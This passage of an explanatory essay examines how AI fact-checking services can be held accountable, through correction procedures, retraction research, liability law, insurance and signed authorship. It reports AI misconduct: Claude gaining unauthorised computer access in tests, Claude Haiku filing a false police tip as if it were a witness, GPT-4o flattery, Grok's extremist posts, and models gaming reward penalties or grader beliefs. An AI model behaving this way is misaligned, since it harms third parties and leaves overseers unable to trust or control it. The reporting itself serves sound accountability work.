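Entry fees need less administration, because nobody has to decide whether an operator has misbehaved. But people differ in how much they can afford. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich members mind losing a given sum only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A fee large enough to stop the rich from cheating and starting again would keep the poor out. For AI services, a fee that would ruin a hobbyist might be negligible for a large company.

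A fee is easier to justify if it pays for something useful. Suppose each new service had to pay outside experts £10 a verdict to score 200 of its answers to fresh claims. An honest newcomer would pay £2,000 and get the start of a track record. The operator with 1,024 services would pay about £2 million. Even with that many services, 200 claims are far too many for guessing to produce a perfect score. This would work better than a waiting period, because the operator would have to pay again for every new name.

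Weighting raters matters most on open platforms, where anyone can leave a rating. Halborn, a security company, recommends that people who vouch for an agent put down a deposit proportional to the score they vouch for. This makes bad ratings expensive, but a rich attacker can still buy influence. *AgentValve* instead limits how much money is at risk. If honest agents have together extended £500 of trust to a group of agents, the group can't increase that amount by adding fake members or having them vouch for one another. This kind of limit suits payments better than verdicts, since it is hard to say how many pounds a reader risks by believing a photograph is real.

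Example Checks could combine several of these remedies. Before the service opened, its owners would prove their identities to a registry and pay for a test on fresh claims. The service would post a bond that started small and grew with its readership, and an outside body would choose the experts who scored its verdicts. If the owners later closed Example Checks and opened a new service, the registry would print the old scores on the new service's page.

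## Correcting and retracting AI verdicts

An operator that keeps its record of past verdicts will eventually find mistakes in it. It can correct a mistaken verdict by replacing it with the right one, or retract it by publicly withdrawing it, with or without a replacement. Scientists and fact-checkers have done both for decades, with mixed results.

### What a retraction costs the author

Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, studied what happens to a scientist's earlier papers when a journal retracts a later one. Citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to closely matched papers by other people. There was no such loss when the scientists had reported the error themselves. Self-reporting may not fully explain this difference, because the errors people report themselves are probably more often honest mistakes.

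Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, separated honest mistakes from misconduct. They followed 376 researchers at American medical schools who had a paper retracted, and 759 who had published in the same journals without a retraction. They counted only citations to papers written before the retraction and in a different subfield from the retracted paper, so that any change would reflect what people thought of the author. Citations fell by 10% on average and by almost 20% in clear cases of misconduct. Eminent scientists lost more than others after misconduct, but the study found no sign of this after honest mistakes.

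Eminence has the opposite effect within a team. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, found that eminent co-authors lose few citations after misconduct, but it can end their junior colleagues' careers. A small fact-checking site that rents a famous company's model might likewise take most of the blame for a shared error.

Azoulay and colleagues explain the penalty with Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the probability, in readers' eyes, that an author is reliable, and suppose unreliable authors have retractions *α* times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, *p* falls to

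*p* / (*p* + *α*(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 90% and *α* is 4, a retraction reduces *p* to 69%. If *α* is only 1.5, because careful people make that kind of mistake nearly as often, *p* falls to 86%.

The model's assumption that *α* is at least 1 is reasonable for retractions but may be wrong for corrections. A careful fact-checking service looks harder for its mistakes, so it might publish twice as many corrections as a careless one. In that case *α* is 0.5, and a correction should raise readers' trust from 90% to 95%.

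Retractions also harm work that was not retracted. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied more than 1,100 retractions and found that related papers lost 5% to 10% of their citations, and more when the cause was misconduct. An operator that explains exactly which verdicts a fault affected gives readers less reason to doubt the others.

### Readers who never hear

Many scientists go on citing retracted papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 sampled papers found in a large citation index, 53% were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had only one such late citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Few people who cite retracted papers seem to know about the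 retraction. According to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), only 5.4% of passages citing retracted papers in one biomedical archive mention it.

Part of the reason is that journals are slow. The Academy of Management (2013) cited an estimate that retracting an article takes two years on average, and longer if a senior scholar is involved. Another part is how news travels. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) describes a model in which people pass on a false finding, and later its retraction, to people they know. People who never heard the finding have no use for the retraction, so they don't pass it on. Some people learn the false finding and never meet anyone who knows it was retracted.

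The model predicts that widely known findings should be easier to retract, because more people care about the news. Memon and colleagues matched 5,256 retracted papers with similar unretracted ones and found that highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction. The model also implies that a later retraction can work better than an early one, because more people have heard the claim by then. A verdict service still shouldn't delay its retractions, because it can keep a list of who received each verdict and tell them directly, even if only twelve people asked about an obscure picture.

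Corrections have to reach machines as well. Gracia estimated that a collection of scientific papers used to train language models contains about 12,200 retracted ones. In 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. In another test, five models had to choose between the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of European law to say which applied. They chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When each version had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for this problem, and an AI model did nearly all the reading and judging for the study, but the remedy takes little work in any case. A service should write "withdrawn" and the date into the text of the old verdict, where its own search tools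 and other people's will find it.

### How fact-checkers correct themselves

*Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined the websites of all 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose code requires them to correct every known mistake other than typing errors. Nearly all had a corrections policy, but between January 2024 and October 2025, 19 of them published no corrections, and the typical member published less than one for every 100 fact-checks.

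The members published 490 corrections, of which the researchers read 299. Most of those were minor updates or changes of spelling and style, and only 18.7% changed the verdict or the method behind it. If the rest were similar, 62 organisations made about 90 such changes in 21 months. This could mean that they are rarely wrong, but an organisation that never looked for mistakes would also publish no corrections.

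Two-thirds of the corrections did not state who was responsible, and more than a third did not explain the cause. Fact-checkers were much faster than journals, making 37% of their corrections within 24 hours and 26% after a week or more.

Changing the verdict is the most serious kind of correction. When fact-checkers at The Journal, an Irish news site, change a verdict because of an error or new information, they explain the change in the article. The two reasons are worth separating, because a verdict that a minister is in office becomes out of date when the minister resigns, but it was not a mistake.

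AI services have begun to copy these policies. ANN Verify, which checks facts with what it calls a seven-layer AI pipeline, promises to log every correction publicly and delete nothing. In explaining why mistakes happen, it mentions new information, changed sources and human review, but not the AI.

### Why a chatbot's apology isn't a correction

If a user tells a chatbot it has made a mistake, it will usually apologise and give a new answer. Only that user sees the new answer. Everyone else who received the false verdict still has it, and the next person to ask may get it again, because the conversation hasn't changed the model's weights. The apology is also poor evidence that there was a mistake, since chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

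In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of children, it wrote a heartfelt apology at a user's request. Several news outlets reported the apology as though it were a statement from the company. Ars Technica pointed out that Grok had also written a defiant refusal to apologise when another user asked for one.

A real correction changes the published verdict and reaches the people who relied on it. For an AI service, it would take seven steps.

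1. **Receive the complaint.** Anyone can complain, including the subject of a verdict. The record number tells the operator which verdict they mean.
2. **Reproduce the error.** The operator runs the same configuration on the saved evidence ten or twenty times. If it is wrong every time, the fault is systematic. If it is wrong once in twenty, the reader was unlucky, and other readers will be too.
3. **Find the cause.** The operator changes one thing at a time, such as the instructions, the search results or the model, until the error goes away.
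4. **Rerun similar verdicts.** The operator searches its records for other verdicts that the same fault could have affected.
5. **Notify those who saw them.** A message to each reader is best. A notice the next time they open the app is second best, and lets the service keep less personal information.
6. **Publish the notice.** It should give the old verdict, the new one, the cause, the number of other verdicts affected and the name of whoever is responsible.
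7. **Update the record.** The correction goes into the public log as a new entry, and the original verdict still counts as an error in the service's score.

The second step can fail if the operator rents its model and the supplier has switched off the old version, because nobody can then rerun the verdict. The operator can still check the claim by hand, but it may never learn the cause. If it can't establish the right answer either, it should retract the verdict.

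### Twenty thousand errors in a million verdicts

Suppose a service has issued a million verdicts and 2% are wrong. If readers report 5% of the 20,000 errors, the operator learns of 1,000. Correcting only those would leave 19,000 wrong verdicts in place.

It could instead sort the 1,000 by cause. If every kind of error is equally likely to draw a complaint, each reported error represents 20 errors.

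| Cause | Reported errors | Likely total |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool gives the wrong date for a photograph | 150 | 3,000 |
| Model accepts an altered screenshot as genuine | 120 | 2,400 |
| Search tool finds last year's statistics | 80 | 1,600 |
| No shared cause found | 650 | 13,000 |

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, classifies such repeats as "variants". In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) define a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one. They introduced the term because one AI system can produce a very large number of incidents and a collection of variants makes a good safety test for later systems.

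The operator starts with the dates. Its records show that the faulty tool supplied a date for 40,000 other verdicts, of which about 2,850 are wrong. It repairs the tool and reruns all 40,000. Suppose the new run corrects 90% of the wrong verdicts, or 2,565, but makes 1% of the right ones wrong, or about 370. One changed verdict in eight would then be a new mistake, so a person should check the changes before the service publishes them. Checking them at three minutes each would take about 147 hours. 150 complaints would thus lead to more than 2,500 corrections that nobody had asked for.

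The old statistics are just as easy to repair. The screenshots are harder, because the operator may know that its model judges them badly but not have a better one. It could retract every verdict that called a screenshot genuine on appearance alone. If there were 10,000 such verdicts, it would withdraw about 2,280 unreported errors and 7,720 correct verdicts. This is probably worth doing, since readers can't tell which verdicts are wrong.

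Altogether, the operator would have dealt with about 7,200 of its 20,000 errors, or 36%.

Errors in an AI system's verdicts are easier to repair when they share a cause. If a newspaper reporter has been misreading dates, an editor has to go back through the articles one by one. But the AI system's advantage exists partly because the shared cause produced so many errors in the first place, whereas a thousand human fact-checkers would not all have misread the same date.

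Readers complain only about errors they can recognise, so the 1,000 reports will overrepresent some causes and miss others. The operator should sort the errors found in its random expert reviews by cause too.

Companies already search their records on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases, but it left out some tests that also had internet access, and those contained a fourth. The company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth step is open to the same mistake as the first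 scan, because even a very good search can't find errors in records that the operator forgot to include. Using Claude to review Claude is also risky, since the reviewer may share the faults it is looking for.

### What companies have done after failures

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and it began flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the update's release. The company explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because other results looked good.

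OpenAI acted quickly and found the cause, but withdrawing the configuration only prevented new errors. The bad advice it had already given stayed in people's chat histories, and OpenAI didn't mention in its explanations contacting anyone who had received it.

xAI, the company behind Grok, has also been frank about causes. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies on X. xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation, and began to publish the instructions so that outsiders could inspect them. In July, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and explained that an update, live for 16 hours, had caused Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. By this standard, both statements are better than the many fact-checkers' corrections that give no cause.

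xAI also set about deleting Grok's offensive posts. Deletion protects people who haven't seen a false post, but those who have seen it learn nothing, and outsiders lose the evidence of what went wrong. Marking each post as withdrawn would be better for an ordinary false verdict, though a company has good reasons not to keep praise of Hitler on display.

The third case is closer to a verdict about a particular event. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything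 destructive, but not submitting forms.

The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about it, called the delay "unacceptable".

The rest of Anthropic's response followed the procedure fairly well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped the tip with other cases into four kinds of behaviour, and the company notified each government agency involved. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that once notified, the police could find the tip in their files. Anthropic also said that it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations,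 which should stop the error from recurring there even if the training doesn't work.

However, the first step was impossible because Claude had written as though it were a witness, so the police could not have known to complain to Anthropic. Only the operator could have found this error. If the form had included a signed record naming Anthropic, the police could have asked about it the next morning.

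### Who keeps the record of errors

In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the Philadelphia tip, but outsiders cannot check it for the unnamed organisations.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, had already complained to Anthropic about its answers on the earlier cybersecurity incidents. The company had not released the logs he asked for or told him how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. An operator can have good reasons to withhold logs, which may contain private data or show attackers what to do, but it has fewer reasons to withhold a count.

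Public incident databases can fill some of the gap, but they depend on what operators and journalists disclose, and they contain mistakes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. One of these, *Anthropic AI Models Restricted Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), refers to Claude Fable 5 as "Claude Viable 5", so anyone who searched the summaries for the model's real name could miss the entry. An incident record is itself a set of verdicts, and somebody has to be responsible for correcting it.

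### Share, delay and reach

A service could publish three figures about its corrections.

The first measure is the share of its errors that the service has corrected. Spelling changes shouldn't count as corrections. The total number of corrections is a poor measure because it rises with the number of errors as well as with the effort to find them. Experts can estimate the share from their monthly reviews of random verdicts. If they review 200 a month and 2% are wrong, they will find about 48 errors in a year, and they can check whether the service had already corrected each one. If it had corrected 17, the estimated share is 35%, with a 95% range of about 23% to 50%.

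The second is delay, which should be counted from when the service issues the verdict. If it were counted from when the operator noticed the error, Anthropic's delay in Philadelphia would be nine days instead of 81, and an operator could improve its figure by checking for errors less often.

The third is reach, the share of the false verdict's readers who later saw the correction. It can matter more than speed. Suppose 5,000 people read a false verdict on the first day, 3,000 more during the rest of the week, and 2,000 after that.

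| Response | Readers left with the false verdict |
|---|---|
| Corrected after a day, nobody notified | 5,000 |
| Corrected after a week, 60% of earlier readers notified | 3,200 |
| Corrected after a day, 60% of earlier readers notified | 2,000 |

The service can measure reach only among its own readers. It cannot count people who saw a screenshot, so the published figure will be too high for any verdict that spread widely.

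An average delay also leaves out every error that the service never corrects. A service that fixed one mistake within an hour and ignored 99 others would have an excellent average. Services should instead report the share of errors found by the experts that had been corrected within 30 days of the verdict. For a fair test, the experts should review verdicts that are at least 30 days old, and the operator shouldn't know in advance which ones they will choose.

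## Deciding who bears the loss when a verdict is wrong

A correction does not repay people already harmed by a false verdict. Suppose a fact-checking service wrongly reports that a restaurant poisoned its customers, and the restaurant loses £40,000 of bookings before the correction appears. Unless somebody else pays, the restaurant bears the whole loss, even though it could not have prevented the mistake.

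Making someone else pay can compensate the restaurant. It will also make future verdicts more careful, but only if whoever pays could have prevented the mistake and expected to pay for it. The loss could fall on the model, the operator, the reader, an insurer or a person who signs the verdict, but most of them at least sometimes fail one of these two conditions.

### Taking points off a model

A language model has no money to lose, but its developer can deduct points for wrong answers during training. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. On questions with known answers, developers usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A guess then scores at least as well as "I don't know", so the model learns to guess.

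Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence *q* with each answer, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score. If *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = *x* − (*q* − *x*)².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 93% | 0.995 | −0.865 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

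As with the Brier score alone, the model scores highest on average when it states its real chance of being right, *p*, and its average score is then *p*². Raising that chance from 80% to 90% therefore adds 0.17 points, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary scheme. On very hard questions, the new scheme rewards improvement less than the ordinary one does, because going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 points.

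Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training made calibration worse, while their version improved it without reducing accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea to the confidence a model states while reasoning, as well as its confidence in the final answer.

The choice of penalty matters a great deal. Damani and colleagues also tried a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can avoid such a penalty by deliberately answering wrong and stating almost no confidence. An honest model that was right 34% of the time would average about −0.30 points under this penalty, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero. In a simple prediction task, the model trained this way soon gave an invalid answer almost every time, which made its calibration nearly perfect and its accuracy zero. With the Brier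 penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of only two percentage points.

A restaurant critic is careful because an unreliable review would lose readers. A trained model has nothing to lose when it gives a verdict, but it may still avoid overconfidence because of its training. Readers have no reason to mind whether the care comes from training or from fear of losing a reputation.

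But the penalties stop when training ends. Reputation gives an author a reason to check only if somebody is likely to expose a mistake. During a model's training that chance is 100%, because a program scores every answer. Afterwards it is zero, unless the developer collects the model's mistakes and trains it again. A critic whose reviews get worse will start to lose readers, but a model can go on being confidently wrong about a new kind of fake photograph without penalty.

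### Learning what the grader believes

A program can grade arithmetic, but a person or another model has to grade most verdicts, and either can be mistaken. Suppose the grader wrongly believes that a genuine photograph is fake. A model that calls it genuine with 95% confidence gets −0.90 points, and one that calls it fake with the same confidence gets almost 1. If the grader's mistakes follow a pattern, the model can learn it, and "95% confident" then comes to mean a 95% chance that the grader will agree.

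Training on users' approval helped make one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattering, and an AI writer trained on Community Notes ratings could likewise learn to please its raters. A developer can reduce the problem by including claims that later events have settled in the training data, and by having experts regrade a random sample with more time and evidence than the usual graders get. If the model scores much better with the usual graders than with the experts, it has probably learned to please the usual graders.

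An operator that rents its model often can't change this training. It can only choose another model, add its own checks or stop publishing, and it will do one of these sooner if mistakes cost it money.

### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. According to Business Law Today, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. It also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

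Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", in a passage that Low (2024) considered one of the two most important in the decision.

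The Canadian law firm Lerners sets out the test that the tribunal applied for negligent misrepresentation:

- the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care;
- what it said through the chatbot was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it was negligent in saying so;
- Moffatt relied on the statement;
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Thompson (2024) reported in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) called the decision an incremental development of existing law on automated tools. Hedley (2024) noted that it came from a low-level tribunal and analysed the problem rather superficially, so other courts may not give it much weight.

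Holding a company responsible for its chatbot is sensible, but the rest of the legal test excludes most readers of fact-checks. A company may owe no duty of care to someone who reads its verdict for free, and someone who believes that a fake picture of a Ryanair window is real has suffered no loss that a tribunal could measure. A company that paid for a report on a supplier and then lost money would have a much better case.

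Customers rarely sue over a few hundred dollars, even when they have a good case. If a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, costing them $650 each, and ten of them sue and win, the operator pays $6,500 for a loss of $650,000. The operator will fix the chatbot if the repair is cheap, as it probably was for Air Canada. But it has little financial reason to spend $50,000 preventing the next mistake unless customers can sue as a group or a regulator can fine it.

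### People whom a verdict defames

A wrong verdict can harm its subject far more than its reader. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. The company alleged that the summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result.

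Courts have let several such cases go forward. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of a suit against Google by James Keene proceed. Keene, an author and television producer, alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence for several convictions and cited Wikipedia, which contained no such claim. He also alleges that false statements kept appearing until at least late September 2026, long after he says he told Google about them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The rulings let the plaintiffs try to prove their cases but do not find Google liable.

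A Munich court held Google liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two local publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the decision (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). MediaPost expects the case to affect other AI platforms soon (*Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

American defamation law depends heavily on fault. A private person usually has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is difficult if no human at the company ever saw it. After a complaint, people at the company know about the mistake. The law therefore gives operators a strong reason to act on complaints and a weaker one to look for errors that nobody has reported.

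The easiest response to a complaint may not make the system more accurate. In December 2024 Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it reached certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison for bribery. Blocking a name prevents the false claim, but it also prevents every true statement about the person. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will similarly stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify.

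Some caution is welcome, and Example Checks already declines to judge criminal accusations against private individuals. But defamation law gives a service no reason to be careful about false verdicts that don't harm anyone's reputation. It may even make a service too ready to clear people. If a minister really took bribes, a verdict of "no evidence" is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a verdict of "true".

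### Bills about what AI agents do

Members of the US Congress drafting AI liability bills have mostly focused on agents that do damage, such as by breaking into computers. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The bill would also impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, who is one of its three sponsors (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

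A false answer to a reader's question probably would not count as an action against a third party. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police is closer to what the draft describes, since the model submitted a form on its own initiative. The draft would also put the loss on the developer. This makes sense when the model caused the error, because the developer can fix it for everyone, but less sense when a fact-checking service has connected a good model to a bad search tool.

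Other proposals divide the loss differently:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make operators and developers liable, in criminal and civil law, for hacking by AI agents |
| AI LEAD Act | Apply product liability to AI systems, including for defective design and failure to warn |
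| RISE Act | Shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclose information about their models |

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) are the sources for the first two. The Senate Judiciary Committee published a summary of the third, and VentureBeat (2025) described the fourth. Product liability could matter most for verdicts, because a developer that knew its model was bad at judging photographs might be liable for failing to warn anyone. The RISE Act would instead shift more of the loss to doctors, lawyers and other professionals, who would remain responsible for advice they gave with the help of AI.

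### What a disclaimer does

Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes, and their terms of use also limit the provider's liability. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's standard terms capped it at $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous year, whichever was greater. A user who lost $10,000 by following a false verdict would bear nearly all of the loss, unless a court refused to enforce the cap.

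A warning shown to the user can weaken a legal claim by the person a verdict is about, even though that person never agreed to any terms. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

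A verdict service therefore faces an awkward choice. Telling readers not to rely on its verdicts defeats the purpose of publishing them, but if it invites readers to rely on them, courts will be less sympathetic when it points to a warning at the bottom of the page. Air Canada's link to the correct policy was also a sort of disclaimer, and it did not help the airline.

A general warning also leaves checking to readers, who are the worst placed to do it. If 5,000 readers each spend two minutes checking the same verdict, that takes about 167 hours in total, and many will lack the skill to find the mistake. An editor might find it in half an hour. In practice, hardly any readers check, and the operator has no more reason to check than before.

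A specific warning is easier to defend than a general one. A reader who learns that a service is wrong about 18% of photographs can check a photograph elsewhere before sharing it, so it is fairer to leave some of the loss with that reader. The operator also has to measure its errors to write such a warning.

### Insurance and the price of being wrong

A small service that lost a large defamation case would probably go bankrupt before the restaurant got its £40,000. Insurance makes the victim more likely to get paid. Publishers have long bought media liability cover for defamation, and consultants buy professional indemnity cover for bad advice. These policies may cover mistakes made with AI unless the wording excludes them.

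Insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of these removes AI-related claims from the part of a general business policy that covers defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader "absolute" exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. In July 2026 Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions. A fact-checking service that issues AI verdicts could easily buy a policy and later find that it excludes the service's main activity.

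Some companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a startup, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model first and pays out if the model later performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. If the chatbot had been 85% accurate all along, the same mistakes might not trigger a payment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, combines insurance with an audit against its own safety standard.

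An insurer with money at risk has a good reason to find out how often a system is wrong. Suppose Example Checks issues 12,000 verdicts a year, 5% of them are wrong, and one error in 200 leads to a claim costing £8,000 on average. The expected cost is

12,000 × 0.05 × (1/200) × £8,000 = £24,000.

If the insurer adds 40% for its expenses and profit, the premium is £33,600. Halving the error rate would save the service £16,800 a year, enough to pay for a good deal of checking.

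Readers could also use premiums to compare services. If two similar services bought the same cover and one paid twice as much, readers would learn that a well-informed insurer expected that service to cause twice the losses. But premiums are usually private, and they depend on the size of the policy and how much of each claim the service pays itself. For a fair comparison, services would have to publish the price of a standard policy.

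Claims alone would make this score very noisy. A service that averages three claims a year will have at most one in about 20% of years, and a service that averages half as many will have three or more in about 19% of years. An insurer that set its prices from last year's claims would often charge the better service more. It could learn much more from an expert review of 200 randomly chosen verdicts, which readers also need.

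A premium reflects expected payouts, so false verdicts that nobody would sue over hardly affect it. A service could lower its premium by refusing to name companies, without improving its verdicts. Once the service is insured, each extra mistake costs it little until the policy comes up for renewal. Insurers deal with this by making customers pay the first part of every claim.

The hardest problem for insurers is that many services use the same few models. Ordinary insurance works because one customer's house fire rarely coincides with another's. If a model update made 1,000 fact-checking services repeat the same libel in one week, their insurer would receive 1,000 claims at once. This risk may explain some of the exclusions better than the number of claims so far.

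### Deloitte's footnotes

Having people sign a document is an old way to give them a stake in it. In 2025, Deloitte Australia produced a report for the country's employment department on a system of penalties for welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an AI system based on GPT-4o. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its roughly A$440,000 contract. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

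This is roughly how a stake should work. The firm could have prevented the mistakes by spending a few minutes looking up each footnote, and within about three months it had lost money and was badly embarrassed. Other consultants who read the news had a reason to check their own footnotes. But the firm suffered these losses because an outsider happened to know the literature well enough to recognise a fake reference, after the client had already accepted and published the work.

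A signature can also bring blame without real control. Hu and colleagues worry about the "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish (2019). *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the person who takes the blame to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That person protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly the plane.

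An employee who approves 1,000 AI verdicts in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the employee can check only 32 and signs the other 968 without checking them. Punishing the employee for an error in one of the 968 is unfair and useless, because checking them all would take another 242 hours. The employer should bear the loss because it decided how many verdicts one person had to sign.

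European law lets a publisher drop the AI label from a text if a human has reviewed it, which gives services an incentive to have people sign AI verdicts. A service that drops the label on this basis should state how many verdicts each reviewer signs and how long each review takes.

### Authors who must explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make sure that people who sign a paper understand it. For its 2027 meeting, all listed authors must be human, as medical journals also require, and they are fully responsible for the contents. They may use AI if they disclose it. In explaining its reasons, STOC says that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Submissions now carry the authors' names and are public online, partly because "authors should be willing to stand behind their work".

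Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. According to STOC's instructions, AI can help with the slides, but a listed author must give the talk and be visible in the recording. Reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. If no video arrives by the deadline, the organisers treat the paper as withdrawn.

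The video is a good but partial answer to Elish's objection. Someone who can explain a proof for half an hour probably understands it well enough to have found some of its mistakes, so it is fair to hold them responsible. But only one author has to appear, and the others may be unable to explain the proof. A junior co-author could still take the blame for a proof that an AI system wrote and a professor presented. Speakers can also rehearse an explanation they only half understand, much like Goldman's coached witnesses.

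The public also can't watch the videos, which are available only to reviewers and the programme committee. The committee has 99 members, and STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 694 hours, or seven hours per member if each video had one viewer. Reviewers don't have to watch any of them. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without the new rules, so it is hard to say whether named authorship and videos put anyone off.

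### A quota that ignores quality

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, limits volume instead. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced an updated limit for all submitters from 1 October, as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. It received 40,363 submissions in September, nearly double the number two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Each person can now submit two papers a month. Avasthi (2026) adds that nobody can have more than three active submissions at a time, and that rejected papers count towards the monthly total.

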